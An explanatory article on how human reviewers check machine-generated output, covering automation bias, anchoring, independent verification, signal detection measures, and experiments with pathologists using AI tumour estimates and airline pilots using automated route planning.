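# Checking machine-generated output: automation bias, anchoring and independent verification

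## Two ways to check an answer, and the errors reviewers make

Much professional work now begins with something a machine has produced. A pathologist looks at a slide for which software has already estimated the share of tumour cells, and a programmer reads code that a language model wrote. What the machine produces, whether a figure, a diagnosis, a plan or a page of text, is called the output, and the person who must accept, correct or reject it is the reviewer. Hospitals, airlines and companies rely on reviewers to catch the machine's mistakes. But reviewers usually see the output before they have made up their own minds, and seeing it affects the judgement they are supposed to use to test it.

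A reviewer can check whether an answer is internally consistent or whether it is correct. The two checks feel alike, but a consistent answer can still be wrong.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits, where the aviation industry and its regulators were adding computers to reduce human error. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on part of that work, Skitka warned that these aids might create new kinds of human error instead of eliminating it.

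One kind of error is the omission error, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a pilot does not notice a gauge moving into the red because the warning system gives no alert. The other is the commission error, in which a person acts on wrong output. For example, a pilot follows a fault warning even though the gauges contradict it.

Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both the pilot who follows the machine's directive without checking anything else and the pilot who sees that the instruments disagree but sides with the machine. An observer outside the cockpit couldn't tell the two apart, but the difference matters for preventing the error. A prompt to consult the gauges might help the first pilot but would do little for the second, who has already looked at them and discounted what they showed. The second *International AI Safety Report*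 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction for automated systems in general, between users who overlook the signs of an error and users who think the system's judgement is better than their own.

It is easy to forget that reviewers can make omission errors with a finished document, because a document has no alarm that could fail to sound. If a machine-written summary of a contract leaves out a penalty clause, the reader is in the same position as the pilot, because nothing on the page points to the missing clause.

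Researchers also speak of complacency, meaning that people monitor a machine too little because they take its reliability for granted. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention plays a central part in both. The exact boundary between them matters little to someone reviewing a finished output.

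Researchers also define automation bias differently. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, counts it only when a reviewer had the right answer alone and then gave it up for the machine's wrong one. This is a clean measure because it excludes people who would have been wrong anyway, but it also excludes omission errors and everyone who never formed a view before seeing the output. Automation bias in the wider sense can therefore be common even when the rate on this measure is low.

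### Anchors and frames

Anchoring is the influence that the first value or answer a person sees has on their later judgement. That value can come from a colleague, a price tag or last year's budget as well as from a machine, and it need not be informative. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, describe people as systematically influenced even by random starting points.

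Researchers often express the pull as the weight of advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A reviewer who guesses 100, reads 200 in the output and settles on 150 has moved half the distance to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the reviewer kept the first estimate, and a weight of 1 means that the reviewer adopted the advice. The weight can also be negative, if the reviewer moves away from the advice. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the formula divides by zero when the first estimate equals the advice. It also requires a first estimate, and a reviewer who opens the output before thinking about the question has none.

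Moving towards good advice is sensible, so the weight a reviewer gives to advice cannot by itself show whether they made a mistake. Anchoring is a bias because it pulls the reviewer further towards the anchor than the information in it warrants.

The reviewer who went from 100 to 150 shows how anchoring differs from automation bias. The reviewer rejected the machine's figure of 200, but it still shifted the estimate. Automation bias can also occur without anchoring. A clerk who forwards an output unread has followed the machine but made no judgement that the number could influence, and in an omission error the machine may have supplied no number at all.

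Rosbach and colleagues note that some researchers treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias. That classification is defensible, but it obscures a practical difference. Telling reviewers that a system is unreliable gives them a reason not to follow it, but it may not reduce the influence of a number they have already read.

An output's frame is the question it answers and the options and evidence it treats as relevant. A frame acts earlier than an anchor, because it determines what the reviewer is estimating, while an anchor shifts the estimate itself. For example, if a machine-written memo compares renewing a supplier's contract for one year with renewing it for three, it has already excluded the option of not renewing, whatever it recommends.

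Frames also differ from automation bias. A frame need not come from a machine, since people set frames for one another through a client's brief or the headings on a form. A reviewer can also be sceptical of a machine and still accept its frame. For example, someone could dispute every cost figure in the contract memo and still consider only the two options it offers, one year or three.

### Checking the answer

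An invented example shows what different checks can find. A manager asks an AI system how sales have changed since last year. The system reports that sales rose from 4.0 million to 5.0 million, an increase of 25%.

A coherence check, the quickest check a reviewer can do, tests whether the parts of an output agree with one another and read as plausible. For example, a report passes if it describes a strong year and says a figure rose 25 percent, from 4 to 5. Five divided by four is 1.25, so the percentage matches the figures, and the description fits the increase.

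Coherence checks are useful because a contradiction proves that there is an error somewhere. If the report had given the increase as 35%, the reviewer would have known at once that something was wrong. But agreement between the parts of an answer doesn't prove that they are correct. In the example, the system calculated the percentage from the figures it had just given, so the percentage would have matched them even if they were wrong.

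A source check compares a statement in the output with the document or data behind it. The reviewer finds in the company's accounts that the 4.0 million belongs to another year and that last year's figure was 4.8 million. Sales therefore rose by 0.2 million, or about 4%, so the year was rather flat, not strong.

The reviewer corrects the report. It is now consistent and agrees with the accounts, but it still does not answer the manager, who had asked how many units were sold. The figures in the report are revenue. If prices went up, revenue could have grown by 4% while the company sold fewer units. Even a careful source check would have missed this, because it covers only the figures in the report, and the corrected revenue figures match the accounts. Only a reviewer who starts from the manager's question will notice that the report gives revenue instead of units.

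Independent verification starts from the question and reaches or tests the answer without relying on the output. A colleague who receives the manager's question but has not seen the report looks for unit sales. The mismatch is obvious when the two answers are compared, because one is in units and the other is in money. The colleague can also make mistakes, such as misreading a table, but there is no particular reason for them to match the AI system's mistakes unless both used the same faulty data.

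If the colleague instead gets the finished report and a request to look it over, their review is a primed check, meaning a second check by someone who already knows the first answer. They may well find the wrong year. But they start with 25% in mind and revenue as the apparent subject, and they would have to question both to discover that the manager wanted something else. A primed check and an independent one look identical on an organisation chart because both involve a second person reviewing the work.

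The checks also take different amounts of work. A coherence check needs only the output and takes seconds, while a source check requires somebody to find the accounts. Independent verification can take nearly as much work as doing the task from scratch, which is the work the machine was meant to save. Reviewers under time pressure therefore have an obvious reason to settle for a coherence check, but it lets through output that is plausible and false. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the United States Military Academy with the general public, notes that AI errors now often take this form and are less often obvious failures.

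Organisations can try cognitive forcing, a step in the procedure that makes reviewers think before they can see or accept the output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that audit software for vulnerabilities, gives the standard example from research on people, which is asking them to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. With the sales report, the reviewer might have to write down which figures the manager's question calls for, such as "units sold, this year and last", before opening the report. This doesn't verify anything yet, but it gives the reviewer something independent of the report to check it against.

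### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Reviewers can rely on AI too much or too little. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Earlier research on automation called these errors misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces those terms to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who treated them as opposite failures. Disuse often follows repeated false alarms, which understandably lead people to ignore the alarm.

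Overreliance and automation bias are related, but automation bias is a tendency in the reviewer, while overreliance is an outcome in which the reviewer accepts wrong output. Suppose a reviewer checks the sales report against the accounts, where a clerk has entered the wrong figure. If the reviewer then accepts the report, they have accepted wrong output without showing much automation bias.

Overreliance also differs from excessive trust, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. Raees and Papangelis stress that a person may have little faith in a system and still have to rely on it. Asking reviewers how much they trust a machine will therefore not show how often they accept its mistakes.

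Agreement between reviewer and machine is weaker evidence of reliance than it seems. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's initial decision matches the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or held the same view independently. The informative cases are those where the two initially disagree, because they show whether a reviewer who started with the wrong answer accepted correct advice, and whether one who started with the right answer rejected bad advice.

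A reviewer who rejects everything is no better at finding errors than one who accepts everything, so suspicion alone does not remedy overreliance. Suppose the AI system in the example writes a hundred sales reports, of which ninety are right. A reviewer who accepts them all passes ten wrong reports, while one who rejects them all passes none but also throws out the ninety good ones, so somebody has to redo all hundred. Neither reviewer helps the manager find the ten bad reports, because their verdicts would be the same whatever the reports contained.

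Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing how people or instruments pick out a signal from noise, makes this precise. It separates two quantities. Sensitivity is the ability to tell one kind of case from another, here wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is the threshold, or how much evidence of error the reviewer wants before rejecting. Sensitivity, written d′, depends on the gap between two rates:

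d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who rejects 30% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones has a d′ of zero, and so does one who rejects 80% of each. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) describes zero sensitivity, for detectors of any sort, as being unable to distinguish signal from noise. Accepting everything or rejecting everything also fails to separate right outputs from wrong ones, although the formula doesn't give a finite number at 0% or 100%.

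The choice of threshold still matters, and according to signal detection theory the best one depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If one wrong output could kill a patient and a needless rejection wastes ten minutes, a reviewer should reject on slight evidence. In an extreme case, the right policy could be to reject everything, but the organisation would then have stopped using the machine and would not need a reviewer.

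*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this distinction to the design of AI tools and argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, do not reveal whether a design has shifted the reviewer's threshold. Remedies can be misjudged in the same way. A stern warning, for example, may lead reviewers to accept fewer wrong outputs simply because they accept fewer outputs of every kind. To show that reviewers have become better at telling right outputs from wrong ones, an experiment also has to report how often they accepted the right ones.

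## How a suggested answer shifts the reviewer's own estimate

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants estimated quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each estimate, a wheel of fortune was spun and stopped at a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 in a group whose wheel stopped at 65. This 20-point difference was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the two arbitrary starting numbers. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

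People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from the result, which is larger when the sequence starts with 8.

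### Adjusting from the anchor

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and move away from it, but stop too soon. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as a loop. A person checks whether the anchor is a plausible answer. If it isn't, they move some distance away and check again. They stop at the first value that seems plausible.

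The error arises because an uncertain person finds a range of values plausible. Suppose a pathologist thinks that between 30% and 50% of the cells on a slide are tumour cells. If the suggested answer is 80%, she adjusts down and stops at 50%, whereas if it is 10%, she adjusts up and stops at 30%. She rejects the suggestion in both cases, but it still determines which end of her range she reports.

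Some direct evidence supports this account. Röseler and colleagues cite a price-negotiation study in which participants recorded each step of their adjustment. The steps all went in one direction and became smaller.

Adjustment away from an anchor explains little when the anchor is already plausible. In *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997), Strack and Mussweiler pointed to an experiment in which people estimated the price of a house listed at $74,900. The anchors ranged from $65,900 to $83,900. All of them were believable prices, so nobody needed to adjust away from them, but they still influenced the estimates. Reviewers mostly face plausible anchors like these, such as an AI system's tumour percentage or a client's figure in an audit.

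### Recalling evidence that fits the anchor

Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective accessibility. To decide whether a quantity is above or below the anchor, people consider the possibility that it equals the anchor and look for knowledge that fits. That knowledge is then easier to recall when they make their own estimate. For example, someone asked whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles may picture the whole north–south extent of the United States, while someone asked about 200 miles only has to think of Louisiana.

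Strack and Mussweiler tested whether the number alone causes anchoring by asking 32 students two questions about a building. For example, the first might ask whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller or shorter than 150 metres (the high anchor) or 25 metres (the low anchor), and the second might ask how tall or how wide it is. When both questions concerned the same dimension, answers after the high and low anchors differed by 1.75 standard deviations. When the dimension changed, the difference was only 0.24. If the number alone were responsible, it should have influenced estimates of width as much as estimates of height. Strack and Mussweiler concluded that people reuse what they recalled about the gate's height, which is less useful for judging its width.

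The experiment counts against the idea that any number a person has in mind will shift their next answer towards it. It is less useful for distinguishing selective accessibility from adjustment, because a person estimating a width has no reason to adjust from a height.

Later tests of selective accessibility have mostly failed to support it. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, tried to repeat a result from *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an earlier study of how people solve anchoring tasks. They ran four experiments with the original kind of test and a fifth with another method, and none produced evidence of selective accessibility. They still called the robustness of anchoring itself remarkable. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* asked people to name an example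 from the category after they had made the comparison with the anchor. If an anchor brings matching knowledge to mind, a high anchor should lead people to name examples with high values, but according to the title, anchoring did not activate such examples.

Other evidence supports selective accessibility. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should add nothing if the estimation question already brings the same knowledge to mind, and found that anchoring then disappeared. But it is hard to give this result more weight than five failed experiments.

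In a third account, the anchor distorts people's sense of the scale rather than their memory, so other numbers on that scale seem smaller after a large one. *Anchoring without scale distortion* tested this by inserting several other comparisons on the same scale between the anchor and the estimate, which should have diluted any distortion. As the title indicates, anchoring did not depend on such distortion.

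### Whether more time helps

Whether extra time helps people may depend on which account is right. If they stop adjusting too early, more time should help them move further from a wrong anchor. But if the anchor makes them recall evidence that supports it, they could spend the extra time gathering more of that evidence.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested how the time available affects people working with an AI system. The 47 participants, recruited online, used ten facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, to predict whether the student would pass a class. After 15 practice cases, they made 36 predictions while seeing the AI's prediction, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with 48% of these wrong predictions when they had 10 seconds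 and 67% when they had 25.

The improvement did not carry over to a second experiment with 479 people. One group worked without the AI. Some of those who saw its predictions had 25 seconds for cases in which the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds for the others. On the low-confidence cases that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 61.8% of the time. People who had the same 25 seconds but also saw the AI's prediction were right 37.5% of the time, about the same as groups whose time did not depend on the AI's confidence. Accuracy was 43.8% among people who also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high. No group saw the label without the matching time limits, so the label alone may explain the higher accuracy.

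It is also doubtful how much of this was bias. Rastogi and colleagues had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate in order to induce anchoring. In the second experiment, the AI was right in 60% of cases, and people alone were right in 61.9%. Someone with that accuracy who is told that the AI is right 85% of the time has good reason to follow it. The participants were misinformed, which is a different problem from being unable to adjust away from a number they have seen.

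The more recent evidence gives little support for extra time as a remedy for anchoring. Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 participants in total, and a time limit did not strengthen anchoring in any of them. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a figure that was either double or half the true length. Estimates after high anchors were on average 1,567 kilometres longer than after low ones, although the rivers were equally long on average. People with a two-minute limit were about as strongly anchored as people with no limit.

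These results count against the adjustment model somewhat less than the number of studies suggests. In the river study, people with the time limit worked about twice as fast but did not report feeling more hurried. Only two of the four studies produced clear anchoring throughout. The others used a visual scale and a forced choice between two answers, and their anchoring effects were patchy or absent, so a time limit had little to strengthen. Röseler and colleagues conclude that researchers should discard the present version of the adjustment model, though they still expect some other version to succeed. For now, the anchoring effect is much better established than any explanation of it, so a remedy needs direct evidence that it works, not just a theory of how anchoring works.

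### How far a reviewer should move

A machine's estimate usually contains information about the right answer, so deciding whether a reviewer has moved too far towards it requires a standard for how far they should move. The wheel of fortune experiment needed no such standard, because the wheel's number contained no information about the United Nations and any movement towards it was a mistake.

The weight of advice measures the actual movement. If the first estimate is 40, the advice 60 and the final estimate 50, then

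Rearranging the formula for that weight, written w, shows that the final estimate is an average of the first estimate and the advice:

final estimate = (1 − w) × first estimate + w × advice

Suppose that neither the reviewer nor the machine tends to be too high or too low, and that their errors are independent. Write σᵣ for the standard deviation of the reviewer's errors and σₘ for that of the machine's. The variance of the error in the final estimate is then

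(1 − w)²σᵣ² + w²σₘ²

and it is smallest when

w = σᵣ² ÷ (σᵣ² + σₘ²)

The best weight on the advice is the reviewer's share of the total error variance. If the reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10 and the machine's a standard deviation of 5, the best weight is 100 ÷ 125, or 0.8. The reviewer who started at 40 should have moved to 56. By stopping at 50, halfway to the machine's figure, she gave the advice too little weight. A weight of 0.5 leaves errors with a standard deviation of 5.6, which is worse than copying the machine's figure every time (5.0). A weight of 0.8 reduces the standard deviation to 4.5. If the reviewer were more accurate than the machine by the same margin, the best weight would be 0.2 and moving halfway would be too much.

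Rosbach and colleagues cite several benchmarks from other research. People move about 30% of the way towards advice on average. One study found about 45% for advice from algorithms, and another found about 54% for general practitioners using an AI system to assess cancer risk. Rosbach and colleagues also cite the view that moving halfway is generally rational. If the reviewer's and adviser's errors are independent, moving halfway is right only when the two are equally accurate. We can't tell whether a doctor who moved 54% of the way relied on the system too much or too little without knowing how accurate the doctor and the system were.

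Shared errors also change the best weight, which becomes (σᵣ² − c) ÷ (σᵣ² + σₘ² − 2c), where c is the covariance between the two sets of errors. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 makes c equal to 25 and raises the best weight from 0.8 to 1. The reviewer's own estimate then doesn't help, because it adds more noise than new information. A machine that always reads 10 points too high, however, deserves less trust than its consistency suggests. If nobody corrects for this bias and the errors are otherwise independent, the best weight falls to 0.44.

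The formula gives the best single weight over many cases. But a machine may be excellent on one kind of image and poor on another, and a reviewer who always gives its answers a weight of 0.8 will move most of the way towards them even when they are badly wrong. A good reviewer would vary the weight, which requires some sign of when the machine is wrong.

### Pathologists and an AI estimate

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, a task familiar to them. A genetic test on a tissue sample needs enough tumour DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates this percentage, the laboratory may test an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation.

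The experts first judged all 20 patches alone. Two weeks later they judged the same patches with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round they had a 10-second countdown for half of the patches. The estimates, including the errors, came from a real detection system, which was highly accurate on about half of the patches and had substantial errors on the rest.

On average, the experts were more accurate with the AI than alone. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

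Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing requires. They treated a judgement as correct if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side. In 29 of these, the switch corrected the expert's mistake. In the other 38, the expert had been right alone but adopted the AI's wrong answer, which gives the reported automation bias rate of 7%. The rate must be higher among cases where this error was possible, because the 560 judgements include many in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start.

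There were 19 of these reversals both with and without the countdown. Their mean error was larger under time pressure, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4.

To measure anchoring, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts each final estimate from the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The model's coefficients are the weights on those two estimates.

| Judgements | Weight on the expert's earlier estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
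|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Without time pressure | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| With time pressure | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert had been | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert had been | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret these figures as moderate anchoring that becomes stronger under time pressure. They also conclude that experts gave poor advice less weight but could not ignore it completely.

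The two-week gap makes both conclusions less certain. An expert who sees a slide again makes a fresh estimate rather than just adjusting her old one, and it would differ from the first even if the AI's figure were hidden. The new estimate and the AI's figure both tend to be near the truth, and therefore near each other, so some of what the model measures as influence can be this agreement.

A calculation with partly invented figures shows how large the problem could be. It assumes that the true percentages vary across images with a standard deviation of 30, and that the expert and the AI make independent errors with a standard deviation of 17, which matches the experts' average error when they worked alone without the countdown. It also assumes that the expert never looks at the AI's estimate and makes a fresh error on the second viewing. The model would still estimate the AI's weight at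 about 0.43, almost exactly what the study found.

That is an extreme case. A pathologist who overestimates a certain kind of tissue will probably do so again, and the more consistent her errors are, the smaller the false weight becomes. The fall in average error also suggests that the AI influenced the experts, since the only other obvious explanation is practice. But 0.44 is more likely to be too high than too low. The count of reversals has a similar weakness, because an expert's estimate could move from 27% to 23% over a fortnight, and so cross the line, without any influence from the AI.

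The increase from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure could also occur without any increase in bias. The experts' unaided estimates were worse with the countdown, and the formula for the best weight implies that people should rely more on advice when their own judgement becomes less accurate. Noisier first estimates would also make the model overstate the AI's influence more.

Rosbach and colleagues support the finding with a second measure, which divides the distance an expert's estimate moved by the sum of that distance and the distance still separating it from the AI's. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference. But the measure ignores direction, as they acknowledge. An expert who goes from 40 to 30 when the AI's estimate is 60 has moved away from the advice and still scores 0.25. The measure was also lower among more experienced experts, by 0.06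 for each step up a four-step scale of years in the field. These experts may have resisted the AI more, or their estimates may have varied less from one viewing to the next.

Sorting the advice by its accuracy creates another problem. The cases where the AI was closer to the truth are disproportionately those where the expert's first estimate was unusually bad. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated this pattern, regression toward the mean, with flight instructors who noticed that trainees did better after harsh criticism of a rough landing. An exceptionally poor landing tends to be followed by a better one whatever the instructor says. Similarly, an expert who was far off the first time will probably be closer to the truth on the second look, and so closer to an AI estimate that happened to be good, even if the advice had no effect.

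With the same invented figures, an expert who never saw the AI's estimates would appear to give them a weight of 0.75 when they were better than her own and 0.17 when they were worse. The weights in the study were 0.74 and 0.30. The high weight on good advice is therefore poor evidence that the experts could recognise it. The weight of 0.30 on bad advice is harder to explain without the AI's influence, because the expert's first estimate was better in those cases and she had little reason to move towards the AI's error on a second look. This is the best sign of harmful influence in these data, though the size of the effect depends on how consistent the experts were between viewings.

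A comparison group that judged the slides twice without the AI would have measured how consistent the experts' own estimates were. The researchers could also have asked for each expert's estimate immediately before showing the AI's, which would have removed most of the noise from the two-week gap. But that would have changed the task, because having reviewers commit to an answer first is one of the proposed remedies for anchoring.

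## How a proposed solution narrows what the reviewer considers

The pathologists who worked with an AI system's estimates knew they had to give a percentage between 0 and 100, so the system's figure could only move their answer up or down that scale. But a diagnosis, a travel plan or a draft contract is one of many possibilities, and a reviewer who starts from it may never think of the others. The proposal can also affect which evidence reviewers look up, how closely they inspect the proposal itself and what they fall back on when they reject an alternative.

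Some of the most detailed evidence on this comes from an experiment in which airline pilots rerouted simulated flights around bad weather. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, describes the experiment for NASA, which funded it with the Federal Aviation Administration. *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) gives a shorter account.

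### Three versions of one planning tool

Airliners often leave their planned route because a storm has grown or the wind has changed. The crew must then choose a new path along the jet routes, the fixed airways between navigation points, weighing safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort. Smith and colleagues built a planning tool for this with two screens. One showed a map of the United States on which the pilot could display current or forecast weather. The other showed the fuel, arrival time and turbulence for the routes the pilot was considering.

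Thirty pilots from eight airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of the tool. In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points one by one, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and time. The second version let the pilot do the same, or set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The automatic version included both tools and also displayed its own route as soon as the flight came up.

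All three groups had access to the same weather data. The researchers told pilots with the automatic version that they could accept the computer's route, keep the original one or develop another. Everyone worked through the same four flights in the same order while thinking aloud.

### Building a route and looking one over

The opening flight went from Portland to Northbrook, Illinois. A solid line of thunderstorms lay across the route, too high to fly over. All 30 pilots went round it to the north, but they left different amounts of room. The computer's route turned towards the destination soon after passing the storm, which brought it close to the storm's forecast position. Nine of the ten pilots who could ask for a route took this one, as did nine of the ten who saw it automatically. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose the same path, while six stayed further north.

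Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single decision. Pilots sketching the route had to choose every leg, and at one navigation point they could either turn towards the destination or continue along the north side of the storm. To choose, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the direct leg ran to the storm, which led them to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one said.

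Pilots who received a complete route mostly looked at it on the national map. They checked the turbulence, saw that the route was quicker than the original and accepted it. The computer had already decided where to turn, so they had no particular reason to zoom in on that spot.

These pilots did consult the evidence. At least nine in each group looked at the radar, and the groups differed little in how many checked the weather fronts or the winds. The one clear difference was that all ten sketchers opened the display of jet routes, while only five of the pilots with the automatic version did. The sketchers needed that display to draw on, so their opening it is not evidence of diligence. But the other five pilots with the automatic version accepted or rejected a route without looking at the airways it could have followed instead.

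Layton and colleagues admit that, as designers, they overlooked the same problem as the pilots with the automatic version. They had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about errors in the forecast, but they did not realise beforehand that this would matter on the Portland flight.

Nobody made a serious mistake on this flight. Layton and colleagues consider the computer's route and the more cautious ones all reasonable, and two of the sketchers wasted some fuel by leaving the original route later than they should have. But the flight shows that people can look at much the same weather and still fail to ask a question they would have asked if they had built the plan themselves.

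### A poor route that some pilots accepted

On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms covered a large area, and some reached 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's limit. The automatic version proposed an eastern route that passed between two large, severe storms. It did not account for uncertainty in the forecast, so it rated the gap as safe. A pilot would know that summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile and that these two might merge. The researchers chose this flight because the computer's suggestion was poor, but they based the weather on real data.

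The route the computer proposed also depended on the limits it was given. When they allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a western route, which the researchers considered much better. When they ruled out all turbulence and precipitation, it proposed the eastern route, which passed between two severe storms even though these limits seem more cautious.

Pilots who had to ask for a route set these limits themselves. One of them allowed light turbulence, got the western route and took it. In the automatic version, the designers had set the limits to zero in advance. A pilot could change them, but he first had to realise that slightly different limits would have produced a different route. The preset limits framed the choice, as the contract memo did by comparing one year with three.

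One of the ten sketchers chose the eastern route, compared with three of the ten pilots who could ask for a route and four of the ten who saw it automatically. Smith and colleagues conclude that the automatic design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan as sketching did. The ratio is correct, but it compares only four pilots with one. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a probability of about 30% for a difference at least this large if the version had no effect on the choice. The Portland flight is much stronger statistical evidence that the design affected the pilots' choices, though it involved no bad route.

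The flights also came in a fixed order, so pilots with the automatic version had already seen two sensible suggestions by the time they reached Cheyenne. Some of them may have accepted the eastern route because they had come to trust the computer, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of seeing a proposal early.

### What the pilots did before they accepted it

The records of these pilots' actions contradict the obvious explanation that they trusted the computer and looked no further. The researchers counted how many pilots worked out routes in more than one direction, such as one east and one west of the storms.

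| Flight | Sketching only | Could ask for a route | Saw a route automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Oakland to Joliet | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction, a higher number than in either other group. The count presumably favours them a little, because the computer had already supplied one direction and they needed to add only one. Even so, at least three of the four pilots who accepted the poor route must have considered another direction.

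One of them compared the computer's route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route and checked it for turbulence. The forecast showed moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of the flight, so he rejected the western route and took the computer's. But in an interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western one.

Several pilots with the automatic version followed this pattern. According to Layton and colleagues, they rejected the alternative on a single criterion instead of comparing the two routes as a whole, then accepted the computer's suggestion by default because they had no other plausible option in mind. They showed no sign of considering how the eastern route would fare if the forecast was wrong.

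The program had searched for a route with no forecast turbulence, so a pilot who compared routes on forecast turbulence could at best find one equal to it. The eastern route was weak because it depended on the forecast, and the turbulence display could not show this dependence. A reviewer who judges alternatives by the criterion the machine used to produce its answer will tend to find the machine's answer best.

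Turbulence wasn't a decisive objection to the western route either. Another pilot, who had asked the computer for a route and received the eastern one, also sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence on it. He raised the altitude of that leg to avoid the turbulence, spent some time comparing his options and flew west. The pilot with the automatic suggestion gave up on the western route because of the turbulence, rather than adjusting it.

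For these reasons, Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" too shallow a label. It correctly describes the outcome, since the pilots accepted a wrong output, but it doesn't explain why they accepted it, and it suggests the wrong remedy. Most of these pilots had already done what they would usually be told to do, which is to avoid accepting suggestions blindly or to consider at least one alternative. They needed to evaluate the computer's route by the same test as the alternative, and to include in that test the risk that the forecast was wrong.

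The evidence about what the pilots failed to consider comes mainly from what they said while thinking aloud. A pilot may have worried about the forecast without mentioning it, so silence is weaker evidence than the remarks of the sketchers who brought it up.

People can also judge on one criterion without a machine's suggestion, as the sketcher who chose the eastern route did. He picked each leg by asking which of the next few navigation points lay further from the nearest storm, and these choices led him between the two large storms. He never compared east with west, and he too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects, in which a person discards options one criterion at a time. Its consequences differ when a suggestion is already on the screen. A sketcher who rejects a route has to draw another, and two of them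 made six attempts before they chose one. A pilot with the automatic version could stop after rejecting a single alternative, because he still had a complete plan.

### When the suggestion was better

The results from the Oakland to Joliet flight favor the computer. A line of storms again blocked the way, and a southern detour looked attractive because the southern storm looked smaller, but there were headwinds to the south and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one of the pilots who could ask for a route and none of those who were shown one automatically. The southern routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer.

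Layton and colleagues attribute this partly to the large number of possible routes and partly to the amount of data. Three sketchers never opened the wind map, so they did not notice the headwinds. People who build a plan themselves attend to what the next step requires, and choosing a leg around a storm does not require looking at the winds.

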